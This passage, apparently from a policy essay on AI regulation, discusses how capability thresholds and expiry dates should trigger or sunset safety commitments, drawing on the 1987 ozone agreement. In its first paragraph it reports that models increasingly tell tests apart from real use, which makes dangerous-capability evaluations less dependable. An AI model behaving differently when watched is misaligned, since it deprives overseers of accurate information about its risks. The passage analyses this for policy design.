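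The threshold has to measure the right thing, though. The compute threshold in American state laws already misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant but less dependable, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. It can also be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR found at Anthropic. A commitment would be harder to miss or evade if any of several thresholds could trigger it and someone other than the developer judged whether one had been crossed.

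#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a bad rule easier to remove, and may win votes from legislators who doubt the rule is necessary. It can also end a good rule when it is most needed. A four-year law that takes effect in January 2028 would lapse in January 2032, on the last day of the five-year takeoff in the first table.

The ozone negotiators chose a better default in 1987 by making the 50% cut in CFCs automatic unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI law could similarly stay in force unless a large majority voted to end it, while its technical thresholds expired every year. Regulators would then have to update the thresholds, but they would keep their power to act if they missed a deadline. The old thresholds could still apply until the new ones were ready, to prevent a gap.
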